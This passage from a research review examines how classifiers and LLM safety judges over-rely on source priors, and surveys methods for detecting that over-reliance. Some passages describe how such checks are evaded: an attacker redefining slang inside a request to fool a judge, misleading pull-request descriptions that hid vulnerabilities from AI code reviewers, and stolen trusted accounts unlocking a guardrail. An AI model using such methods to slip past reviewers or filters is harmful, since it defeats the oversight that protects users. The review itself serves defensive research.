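The free-builder study suggests that a filter could be more accurate if it judged the page itself rather than only the address. Its adapted detector was 97% accurate on equal numbers of phishing and harmless pages, all made with free builders, while a model that read only the address was 68% accurate. The detector caught 97% of the phishing pages, and 96% of the pages it flagged were phishing, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones.

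Phishing is much rarer in ordinary browsing, so Dalton and colleagues built more realistic tests in which it made up between 0.05% and 5% of pages. If the adapted detector's error rates stayed the same, then at 5% it would flag about four harmless pages for every five phishing pages it caught. At 0.05%, it would flag about 83 harmless pages for each phishing page. A browser whose warnings were wrong that often would have a strong reason to take the domain's good record into account.

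## Experiments on language models used as safety judges

Many developers use a language model as a safety judge, giving it a user's request to a chatbot and a definition of "unsafe" and asking for a verdict. The model has priors from its training about which topics, words and authors are harmful. Researchers can measure the effect of these priors more cleanly here than in hospitals or mail systems, because they can give a judge the same item twice and change only the text around it.

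A direct test of how much a judge trusts a source would present the same item, changing only its apparent source, and compare the judge's risk verdicts. Experiments on code review come closest to this. Most of the others change something else, such as the definition of "unsafe", or measure something else, such as which of two answers the judge considers better, so they are relevant only by analogy.

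### New information and new definitions

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were trained specifically for safety checks. All 13 were released between 2024 and March 2026, so they do not include today's strongest models.

The researchers divide a verdict into two steps. The judge first works out what a request is about and how severe it is, and then applies the safety definition to that reading. They measure how far each step responds to the prompt:

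context-sensitivity = share of verdicts that change when the prompt explains an unfamiliar term or event

steerability = share of verdicts that change when the prompt gives a different safety definition

The researchers tested the first step with 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of many judges' training data. They designed each request so that nobody could tell whether it was safe without knowing the new term. Adding an explanation raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. When the researchers shuffled the explanations so they no longer matched the requests, scores barely changed.

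Correct explanations did not consistently help on a second collection, which contains 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Most judges probably interpreted the regional terms correctly without them. Low context-sensitivity is therefore not a fault in itself, because an explanation should not change the verdict of a judge that already interprets the request correctly.

Steerability is easier to interpret because the new definition determines how many verdicts should change. Under one new definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under another, mentioning any of five sensitive topics was unsafe, even in a question about where to find help with self-harm. In the multilingual collection, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts (about 39 of 779 requests) when they should have changed more than 15% (at least 117). Accuracy under the new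 definitions fell by up to 15 percentage points.

Leaving out the safety definition barely changed the judges' accuracy under the original definition. They had apparently learned a similar definition in training and mostly kept to it. They could follow unusual instructions that did not conflict with their training. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most were over 95% accurate on texts about sport and other harmless subjects. The same rule made all the multilingual requests safe, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya still got 15% to 45% of them wrong.

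Removing the idea of safety from the task also helped. When the judges had to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same two new definitions, steerability more than doubled. Steerability counts wrong changes as well as right ones, but balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) also rose in eight of ten comparisons. In one of the other two, it fell from 68% to 49%, about the same as guessing. The neutral prompt also stated each category's conditions more directly, which may explain part of the gain.

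Under the stricter of the new definitions, a judge that keeps its old verdict passes requests it should flag. A filter that trusts a familiar kind of message too far makes the same error. But the experiment did not vary the source of any request, and a new definition changes which items count as harmful rather than providing evidence that an item is harmful.

### Word frequency as a stand-in for the prior

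Bayes' rule implies that new evidence should move a weak prior more than a strong one. Alloula and colleagues tested this by estimating how much the judges already knew about each request. They scored each request by how often its rarest word appeared in large samples of web text, leaving out the most common words in the language. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words. About 25% of the words in the new-slang collection never appeared in the samples, compared with 3% in the multilingual one, and judges changed their verdicts about twice as often on the new-slang collection.

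The measure fails when a common word acquires a new meaning. One request used basketball player LeBron James's first name as a sexual euphemism, and an explanation changed 38% of verdicts. The sentence made little sense if "LeBron" meant the player, which may have made the judges more likely to accept another reading. Another request asked about "learn Chinese", which sports fans use as a taunt. That sentence reads naturally in its ordinary sense, and no verdicts changed. Keeping the same verdicts may have been right, since the request looks harmless in either sense.

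Using one word count for every judge also ignores differences in the models' training data. Word frequency indicates how familiar a request is, but not whether the judge's prior leans toward safe or unsafe. The names of a common accounting program and a notorious virus could be equally frequent but carry opposite priors. The correlation therefore supports the idea that familiarity makes verdicts harder to change, but it doesn't show that familiar items get too much trust.

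Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to false or irrelevant information. An attacker who can explain the slang in their own request can define a harmful term as a harmless one. A judge's accuracy does not indicate how adaptable it is. Neither steerability nor context-sensitivity was significantly correlated with agreement with human labels, although judges that adapted to one new definition tended to adapt to the other.

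### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

Some safety systems assess risk from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request, instead of asking the model for a verdict. A small classifier called a probe converts the activations into a risk score. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether such probes can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic.

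Schwarz used 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday ones to build a probe for each of five open models. Each probe takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups and scores a new request by how far its activations lie in that direction. Schwarz set the threshold so that 95% of a second set of 100 harmful requests scored above it. On a broad test of 320 harmful and 250 harmless requests, the probes had an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999.

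The main test used 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic and had a similar form, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, such as analysis or authorised defence. The AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs. The table shows the results at thresholds set on the original data. It includes three other kinds of probe, which Schwarz trained on the same requests, and two classifiers that used only the words or letters in a request.

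| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Main probes | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Alternative probes | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Text only | 73–79% | 66–80% |

The main probes flagged nearly all the harmful requests, but also most of the legitimate ones. The probe for Mistral 7B, for example, flagged 69 of the 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 legitimate ones. Within these pairs, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of harm. On the broad test, the same probe flagged only 3 of the 250 harmless requests, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 80.

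The false blocks are the opposite error. A legitimate request gets a high score because requests on its topic are usually harmful. The text-only classifiers' results support this explanation. Their AUC was 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test, where vocabulary alone was almost enough to separate the two groups, but only 0.535 to 0.567 on the matched pairs.

By contrast, the alternative probes blocked few legitimate requests but missed between a third and four-fifths of the harmful ones. A classifier that trusts a low-risk source too far also passes harmful requests, but Schwarz did not vary the source or add reassuring features. These probes may simply have learned what the harmful training requests looked like and failed to recognise others.

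A better threshold would not have fixed the main probes. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. The harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but legitimate requests on one topic often scored higher than harmful requests on another.

The activations did contain the missing distinction. For three of the models, Schwarz trained classifiers on the activations from matched pairs, and they reached an AUC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. That figure probably overstates how well they distinguished the requests by meaning. Text-only classifiers trained in the same way reached about 0.95, so the wording of the pairs must have contained clues. A language model had drafted the pairs, and an automated check found that only 72% had the same form of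 request on both sides.

Even a perfect reader of the text would lack some relevant facts. Someone investigating a break-in and someone planning one could send the same question about a piece of malware, and whether to answer may depend on who is asking. Schwarz did not vary the sender's identity or authorisation, so these experiments test a prior about topics, which is similar to a prior about sources but not the same.

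### Code with a reassuring label

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It asked eight models whether pieces of code contained security flaws, changing only the text around the code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a summary of this line of work, describes three kinds of added text: information about the code's author, a particular framing of the task, and a note that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable.

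The added text changed how often the models flagged code, but not how well they distinguished flawed code from sound code. The shares of flawed and sound code they flagged rose and fell together, and precision, the share of flags that were right, stayed about the same. The effect remained when the researchers turned off random variation in the models' answers.

A changed prior would produce this pattern, because it shifts the odds for flawed and sound code alike. A reassuring label would then do the most harm in borderline cases. Suppose the label halves the odds of a flaw, and the judge flags code with a risk above 10%. A 15% risk falls to 8%, so the code passes, while a 70% risk falls to 54%, so the code is still flagged.

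Halving the odds could be right if the label were true and came from a reliable reviewer, but in practice the person submitting the code may have written the label. Three commercial review tools, CodeRabbit, Qodo PR-Agent and Copilot code review, put contributors' descriptions of their changes into the model's prompt without separating them from the code. *Trusting the Tool* reports that Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions, refined them over repeated attempts, and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from review systems in actual use. Cruder descriptions could backfire by raising suspicion. However, Thornton found that misleading comments inside code had no significant effect on leading models. That test used 100 samples, so it could have missed a modest effect.

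### Experts, governments and repeated claims

Several other experiments change the source directly but measure something other than risk. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of answers and asked which was better. They labelled one answer as a human's and the other as a language model's, then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer six percentage points more often when it had the human label. On 100 pairs of stories, the shift was 16 points for GPT-4o and ranged from 7 to 45 points across the six models. An expert label had more effect than a human one. In the factual task, GPT-4o favoured an expert over an unknown source by 18 points, and a human over an unknown source by 7.

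No model mentioned these labels in more than 2% of its explanations, so anyone reading only the explanations would have missed the effect. Marioriyad and colleagues treat any influence of the label as a fault, which is too strict for factual answers because a judge that cannot check a claim has some reason to prefer an expert's version. But the judge's explanation should then give the label as a reason.

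*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested models on questions with known answers, accompanied by suggested answers that were uninformative on average. Models changed their answers much more when the prompt attributed the suggestions to experts than when it attributed the same suggestions to friends or other language models. Expert labels helped when the suggestion was right and did more harm when it was wrong. In this test, the expert label did not make a suggestion more likely to be right, but the models had no way of knowing that.

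A source label can also lower a score. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models make 192,000 assessments of statements on social, political and health topics. The models' scores largely agreed when no author was given. Attributing statements to Chinese people lowered the scores from all four models, with the largest drop in those from DeepSeek's model.

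In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models respond when two sources contradict each other. They gave the models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. Both versions were equally plausible, and the sources were invented, so the models could not rely on what they had read about real ones. The researchers measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government bodies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Since neither version was true, the experiment cannot show whether the models gave any source too much weight.

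Repeating a claim could reverse that order. The researchers set one table from a government body against claims from social media users, and measured how far each arrangement moved the models' preference compared with a single social media table:

| Social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 34 points |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30 points |
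| Two users, named together above one table | 6 points |

A second independent source should add weight to the evidence, but a second copy from the same user should not. The models came close to doing the reverse. The mail filter made a similar mistake when it counted one supplier's traces three times.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language model judges on false claims about invented people. Without any supporting report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the claims. Two locally run models accepted far more when the number of reports rose from one to three, even when a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note, but this does not show that it could have worked out on its own that the reports had the same source. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report.

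Asking a model which source it finds more credible is not a reliable substitute for testing which source's claims it chooses. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139, the stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to choose between their claims.

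### When a low rating does not prevent action

A risk classifier helps only if its scores affect what happens next. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether credibility ratings affect the actions of assistants that can send messages, make payments, submit web forms and change calendars. They wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. An assistant first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools.

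The table shows the share of notices each assistant acted on. The third column covers only false notices that the assistant had rated 3 or lower.

| Model | False notices, no rating first | False notices, rating first | False notices rated 3 or lower | Genuine notices, rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
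| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

Four of the five assistants acted on most of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. But asking for a rating first reduced the share of false notices they acted on by an average of 15 percentage points, so a test that always asks will underestimate how often assistants act on false notices when they aren't asked for a rating.

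Acting on a doubtful notice isn't always wrong, since some mistakes do little harm. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments, while 117 concerned matters such as changed times and places. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every request in the first group but acted on 48% of the second group, even though it rated the second group's credibility at only 1.7 on average. A wrong calendar entry usually does less harm than a stolen password, so part of this difference may be reasonable. Differences in harm can't explain the results for Qwen3-14B, which acted on almost everything.

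Two follow-up experiments suggest that the user's request mattered more than the notice's credibility. In one, users forwarded a notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, without requesting a particular action. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier number, and legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. In the other, adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. The assistants may have acted because the user's instruction outweighed the notice's low credibility. The experiments did not vary who the user was, so the comparison with trusting a source too far is an analogy.

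A simple warning that notices might be false reduced harmful actions in four of the five assistants. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, it lowered the share of false notices acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also lowered the share of genuine notices acted on from 89% to 48%. If 1% of 10,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and about 4,060 legitimate ones. It would be worthwhile only if acting on a false notice did far more harm than ignoring a genuine one.

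### Guardrails that relax for trusted users

A safety system could use information about the sender when the text of a request cannot show whether they are authorised. *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024) describes a guardrail, a filter between users and a model, that uses a trust score from 0 to 1 for each user. It lets the model answer a request if the request is safe or the user's trust score reaches a threshold, which can be higher for more dangerous information. In one example, the threshold was 0.8 for basic information about explosives and 0.95 for the most dangerous details.

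This is a source prior that someone has built in on purpose. Once a user's score passes the threshold, the verdict that the request is unsafe no longer blocks it. The score combines two parts:

trust score = η × verified trust + (1 − η) × behaviour trust

Behaviour trust is calculated from the user's past messages, using a version of Jøsang and Ismail's Beta formula that gives less weight to old messages and extra weight to unsafe ones. Verified trust comes from outside organisations that confirm facts such as a user's job. The parameter η sets the balance between the two kinds of trust.

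To limit over-generalisation, the guardrail bases verified trust partly on how closely the request matches the user's profession, so a computer scientist's credentials do little to unlock questions about medicine. Source and content therefore interact, rather than contributing independently as they would in an additive score. In tests with highly trusted users, the guardrail allowed 97.53% of harmful requests in the user's own field and 0.83% of those in other fields. Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, allowed 96.30% and 89.94% respectively when told to recognise the user as an expert.

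Those figures show that the guardrail gave access to the users it was meant to, but not that those users should have had it. The users were synthetic, because the researchers could not obtain real profiles, and the comparison counted an expert's access to harmful material in their field as a success. It did not measure how many real experts would misuse the answers, or how often someone else would be using an expert's account.

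The formula could make a stolen account hard to notice. When a top-ranked organisation has verified the user, η is 1, which removes behaviour trust from the total. If no other organisation has verified the user, verified trust is that organisation's rating of the user multiplied by the relevance of the request. An intruder would then get the same score as the owner. Another rule sets η to 0 when behaviour trust falls below a limit, which would expose an intruder who behaved badly enough, but it conflicts with the first rule when a top-ranked organisation has verified the user.

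Hu and colleagues also require users to prove their identity again periodically, whatever their trust score. In their experiments, users had to do this after every ten high-risk interactions. This limits how long an intruder can use a stolen account, but the intruder could still get several dangerous answers before the next check. In a separate demonstration, users who mixed harmful requests with harmless ones gradually lost access. But the behaviour record only tracks whether messages look safe, so a patient attacker could improve their record by asking harmless questions. Misuse of an answer would lower the trust score only if one of the verifying organisations found out.

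## Methods for detecting over-reliance on a source

A developer can test a classifier before release by comparing its scores across sources, and after release by auditing what it passes. Most available tests measure how much a source influences the scores or errors. The developer also needs an estimate of how much the source should count before calling that influence excessive.

### Baselines and comparisons within sources

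The easiest test is to compare the classifier with a baseline that uses only the source. The developer scores every test item at its source's base rate in the training data, which requires a source label and an outcome for each item. If the baseline does nearly as well as the full classifier, a good result on that test set is weak evidence that the classifier can recognise harm. In Zech and colleagues' pooled X-ray test, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

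A strong baseline shows that the source predicts the label, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the source. Showing that the source is recognisable isn't enough either. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell with 99% accuracy which of two collections a skin image came from. Another network could still diagnose melanoma from the same images without using the differences between the collections.

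One way to test the classifier itself is to compare its AUC on the pooled data with its AUC within each source. A pooled AUC well above the within-source AUCs is a warning of over-reliance, as it was for Zech and colleagues' pooled network. But this test cannot detect a classifier that scores everything from one source too low.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared race groups within each of two hospitals, using 117 chest X-ray models. No model's AUC differed significantly between the groups. At the threshold that all groups shared, however, the false-alarm rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. A risk classifier can likewise have similar AUCs across sources but different error rates, so a tester should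 also compare misses and false alarms at the working threshold.

Comparing error rates across sources can also mislead, because calibrated scores usually produce different error rates when base rates differ, and chance alone creates gaps. If a classifier's true miss rate is 20% for each of eight sources, and the tester has 50 harmful items per source, the gap between the highest and lowest measured miss rates will average about 16 percentage points. To estimate the gap expected by chance, Lotfinia and colleagues repeatedly resampled patients, keeping each patient's images together.

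### Conflict test sets

A two-by-two test set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless items from each of two sources, one low-risk and one high-risk. In half of the items, the source and the content conflict, because the item is harmful but comes from the low-risk source, or harmless but comes from the high-risk one. If a classifier is less accurate on these items than on the rest, it may be relying too heavily on the source.

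Achara and colleagues built such sets for several image tasks, with 250 or 500 images in each of the four cells. They trained vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional networks (ResNets) on data in which the label usually matched the source or background, and trained separate ones on roughly balanced data. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst cells, in percentage points.

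| Task, and the misleading feature | Match in training | ViT: skewed data | ViT: balanced data | ResNet: skewed data | ResNet: balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma; image collection | 80% | 38 | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| Tumour tissue; medical centre | 97% | 32 | 11 | 40 | 28 |
| Bird type; background | 98% | 42 | 6 | 24 | 3 |

The balanced networks are a useful control. ResNet had a 28-point gap for tumour tissue even with balanced data, so some cells were probably harder for other reasons. The skewed data added only 12 points to that gap.

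A gap can also reflect reasonable use of the source, since a source that usually matches the label deserves some weight. The overall error rate will not match the rate in ordinary use, because half of the test items are conflict cases.

Finding enough examples for each cell is often the hardest part. At the supplier's base rate of 0.21%, it would take a search of about 120,000 messages to find 250 malicious ones. The number of cells also grows with each feature tested. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) considers only one misleading feature at a time, though it acknowledges that several may operate at once.

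### Swapping the source

A source swap measures how the source affects verdicts on individual items. The tester scores each item, changes only its source, scores it again and counts how often the verdict changes. This needs no outcome labels, and researchers have used it to test language-model judges. In *Signed Evidence Flow*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) describe a general version that replaces one feature with values from a reference population, holds the others fixed and averages the change in score.

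A real difference in base rates should move the score, so a changed verdict can be correct. Suppose 1% of sender A's messages and 5% of sender B's are malicious, and the warning signs are equally informative for both. Changing the sender from B to A should divide the odds by 5.2. A message that scores 30% from B should therefore score 7.6% from A, which changes the verdict if the threshold is 10%. A filter that scores the message at 1% from A has divided the odds by 42, about eight times the correct factor. Because this filter and a correct one both change the verdict, counting changed verdicts doesn't distinguish them, but a tester can do so by comparing the change in odds with the base rates if the source label is genuine and the rates for messages of that type are known.

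Swapping the source can give too low an estimate of its influence if the sender's name changes but the footer and invoice layout stay the same, and too high an estimate if the edit makes the item look unnatural. Achara and colleagues found that covering a randomly chosen eighth of each bird image lowered ResNet's accuracy by eight or nine percentage points. A tester should therefore compare each swap with an irrelevant edit of similar size.

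### Comparing average scores with base rates

A tester with several sources can plot each source's average score against its base rate, separately for harmful and harmless items. Zhang and colleagues used this test on tuberculosis coughs. The most obvious reason for a high-risk source to score higher is that it has more harmful items, and looking at harmful items alone removes that reason. If their scores still rise with the base rate, this suggests that the source, or something associated with it, affects the score.

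The correct slope of average score against base rate is zero only if the evidence is perfect. A classifier that knew only the source would have a slope of 1 for both malicious and harmless messages. In the earlier example, the two senders have base rates of 0.21% and 20%, and the only other evidence is an odd link. A perfectly calibrated filter would give their malicious messages average scores of 1% and 42%, a slope of about 2, and their harmless messages average scores of 0.2% and 15%, a slope of about 0.7.

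A clearer sign of too much trust is that a source's harmful items score, on average, below the source's base rate of harm. If scores were calibrated within the source, they would average out to the base rate, and harmful items would score at least as high on average as harmless ones, so the harmful average could not fall below the base rate. For example, a classifier fails this check if 20% of requests for bank details are malicious but the malicious ones score 2% on average. Passing the check proves little, because a classifier can trust a source too much without scoring its harmful items that low.

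The test needs outcomes from many sources. It can also mislead if harmful items from high-risk sources are more severe and therefore easier to recognise.

### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues varied how strongly a model encoded an attribute and observed how its performance and errors changed. Their main example was a network that detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. The attribute was the patient's age, which can legitimately affect the risk of disease.

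Researchers gave a network a second task, predicting age from the same internal features it used for its first task. A multiplier controlled how the second task changed those features, with positive values strengthening the age information and negative values weakening it. They trained 125 models, using 25 multiplier values and five random starting points for each.

For each model, Brown and colleagues measured the AUC for effusion and how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms varied with age. They also trained a simple predictor to estimate age from the model's features, and used its average error to measure how strongly the model encoded age, with lower error meaning stronger encoding. The warning sign is a negative correlation between this error and the variation in detection and false-alarm rates, which means that these rates vary more with age in models that encode age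 more strongly. They tested the method on the original data and on two altered versions.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced by age | About 0 years | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.883 |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.882 |
| Deliberately skewed | 11.2 years | −0.67 | 0.901 |

Training on the skewed data produced the highest AUC and the strongest sign of over-reliance. The experiment also showed that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it much. Among models whose features predicted age to within about nine years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after skewed training.

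The test does not always show that a model uses the attribute as a shortcut. In a model for skin conditions, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The model encoded age strongly and detected acne less often in older patients, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on how uneven the errors were. The correlation was −0.18 with a p-value of 0.07, so a weak shortcut remains possible.

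To test reliance on a source, a developer could replace age with the hospital or sender. The test requires source labels and retraining the model many times, so a customer cannot run it on a finished product. It also requires enough cases from each source to measure error rates, and a multiplier that changes the encoding. The result shows whether a shortcut is present, but not how strong it is.

Proper use of base rates can also make errors uneven, so Brown and colleagues count an attribute's effect as a shortcut only if it makes errors more uneven without considerably improving performance. They leave the user to define "considerably". They add that a model may give too much weight to an attribute that does affect risk, and too little to more direct clinical evidence.

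### Finding groups of errors

The tests described so far require someone to name the suspect source. Slice discovery instead looks for groups of items on which a classifier often fails. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that cluster a model's internal features or search for dense regions with many errors. Its own method groups errors that involve the same mistaken concepts, such as "dark skin", but people must first supply or generate concept labels.

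*UNBOX* (2026) describes a method that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. Classifiers retrained using the groups it found had an accuracy on the worst group of 88.6% for birds and 90.0% for faces. These results suggest the groups can help repair a classifier, but they don't measure the share of errors the groups contain.

Achara and colleagues do report that share, but their method needs source or attribute labels. It compares the classifier with one network trained to predict the attribute and another trained on balanced data. For each image, it measures which regions influence each network's output. It then sorts images into eight overlapping patterns, estimates each pattern's error rate on half of the test set, and uses those rates to rank the other half.

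The highest-ranked fifth of images contained 31.5% to 73.8% of all errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth. Results were weaker when the attribute was a source. For the two types of network, the share was 43% and 46% when the source was a medical centre, and 40% and 32% when it was a skin-image collection. The selection was also unstable, since separately trained networks had only 26% to 53% of their selected images in common. Half of the test images were conflict cases, so these shares may not hold for ordinary data.

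Automatic detectors can also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on artificial data. Three always raised an alarm, even when there was no shortcut, and four never did, however strong the shortcut was. Requiring at least seven alarms therefore meant, in effect, that four of the other five detectors had to agree. This rule removed the false positives, but it also missed a weak shortcut that only five detectors flagged.

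### Checking the prior against new data

Statisticians have a more direct test of whether a prior fits. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, Box (1980) proposed comparing the observed data with what the model and prior together predict. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the observed result and every result that is no more likely. A small total is a sign that the prior or the model may not fit the data.

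Suppose a filter uses the supplier's full record, 21 malicious messages in 10,100, as its prior for bank-details requests. Staff then check ten such requests at random and find two malicious ones. If the prior were correct, the probability of finding two or more would be about 0.02%. Adding the ten checks to the record would raise the estimated risk only from 0.21% to 0.23%, so the conflict would be easy to overlook.

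*Bayesian Model Checking* (Theimer, 2022) gives a similar example from equipment testing. A system must work more than 90% of the time, and the analyst's prior is equivalent to 99 successes in 100 trials. If the system then fails 12 of 80 trials, the analysis still accepts it, but Box's check flags the prior.

A warning from Box's check can mean that the prior is wrong or that the model of how the data arise is wrong. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, separate the two. They first check the model, then compare the prior with only the part of the data that bears on the unknown rate, here the number of malicious items. In their example, the prior is centred on 20%, and nine successes in ten trials give a tail probability of 0.0001. With one success, the tail probability is 0.74, which gives no sign of conflict.

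The check has several limits:

- In this yes-or-no setting, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely can never produce a warning.
- The result can depend on how the analyst summarises the data, as *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) points out. That paper instead measures how far the data move the prior.
- More data do not make every wrong prior fail. According to *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026), the tail probability approaches the share of the prior that lies on values no more plausible, under the prior, than the true one.
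- A company that tests 10,000 senders at the 5% level could get up to about 500 false warnings.

The checked items must also come from the right group, because ten random messages from the supplier's whole account would probably all be routine and agree with the prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) suggests switching to a weaker prior after a warning.

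### Evidence that cancels out

Opoku and Banahene's method looks for conflict within a single item. It splits the score's distance from the threshold into terms that raise the risk and terms that lower it. If the raising terms total R and the lowering terms total L, then:

conflict = 2 × the smaller of R and L / (R + L)

Suppose a message's low-risk source lowers the log-odds by 4.0 and its warning signs raise them by 3.9. The message falls just below the threshold, with a conflict score of 0.99. Another message, whose only term lowers the log-odds by 0.1, gets the same risk score but has no conflict. A reviewer could use the conflict score to decide which message to check.

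In simulated data, the error rate was 6% in the quarter of cases with the least conflict and 36% in the quarter with the most. On some real datasets, conflict helped rank errors even after allowing for the model's confidence. But on some financial tasks the relation reversed, and confident predictions with little conflict were riskier. Opoku and Banahene therefore test the direction of the relation on held-out cases before using the conflict score, and require at least 20 errors for the test.

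The method can miss a classifier that completely ignores contextual evidence. If the warning signs add nothing to the classifier's score, the source has nothing to cancel, so the conflict score is zero. The results also depend on how the tester splits the classifier's score into terms.

### Random audits

Auditing a random sample of passed items measures misses directly. It also avoids the problem of selective labels, provided that every passed item, including those on an allow-list, can enter the sample. If a share p of passed items is harmful, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If 3,000 checks find no harmful items, the upper limit is about 0.1%.

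| Rate to rule out | Checks needed, if none finds harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If reviewers find one harmful item among the 3,000, the upper limit on the rate of harmful items rises to 0.16%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful item they check. If they recognise only half, the upper limit is 0.2% when they find none in 3,000. An audit spread over a year provides little evidence about an account that a criminal took over last week.

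A low overall error rate can hide a dangerous subgroup. Suppose the supplier sends 1% of a company's mail, 1% of the supplier's messages ask for new bank details, and the filter passes everything the supplier sends. These requests then make up about one in 10,000 passed messages, and a random audit of 3,000 passed messages has a 74% chance of including none of them. Even if 20% of the requests are malicious, the audit has a 94% chance of missing all the malicious ones.

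Sampling the subgroup separately solves this. Fourteen random checks of bank-details requests have a 96% chance of finding at least one malicious request. To show that the subgroup's rate is below 0.1%, however, the company would need about 3,000 clean checks of such requests, the same number as for all its mail. Someone also has to choose the subgroups in advance, and ruling out a 1% rate in each of 50 large groups takes about 15,000 checks. If a group has only 100 items, staff can check them all.

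## Trials of retraining and recalibration

A developer who finds that a classifier relies too heavily on a source can retrain the classifier or recalibrate its scores after training. Retraining aims to make the source less useful to the classifier, or to give more weight to the classifier's errors on conflict cases. Recalibration leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts each source's scores to a different base rate.

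### Equal base rates in the training data

If harm is equally common in every source, the source alone does not help predict harm. A developer can create this condition by removing harmless items from the sources with low base rates. Zhang and colleagues balanced their cough recordings by country, but changed several other things at the same time. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested balancing by itself for nine diagnostic labels, using chest X-rays from four hospital collections.

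In each of 108 comparisons, one study trained one network on images from a single hospital and another on images from two, then tested both networks on both hospitals. It measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among ill and healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 comparisons. The study then balanced the data by removing healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. Balancing improved the two-hospital network in 45 of the 47 cases, but the improved network beat the single-hospital network in only 33 of those. In the other 61 comparisons, where the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26.

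Much of the harm probably came from discarding data. About 1.3% of the NIH's 113,000 images showed pneumonia, against 6.8% at another hospital, so matching the rates would discard about four-fifths of the NIH's images. When Compton and colleagues kept all the training sets the same size, the balanced network did worse than the single-hospital one in 16% of comparisons, down from 27%. A developer can avoid the loss by giving rare items more weight instead of removing common ones, but Compton and colleagues did not test this.

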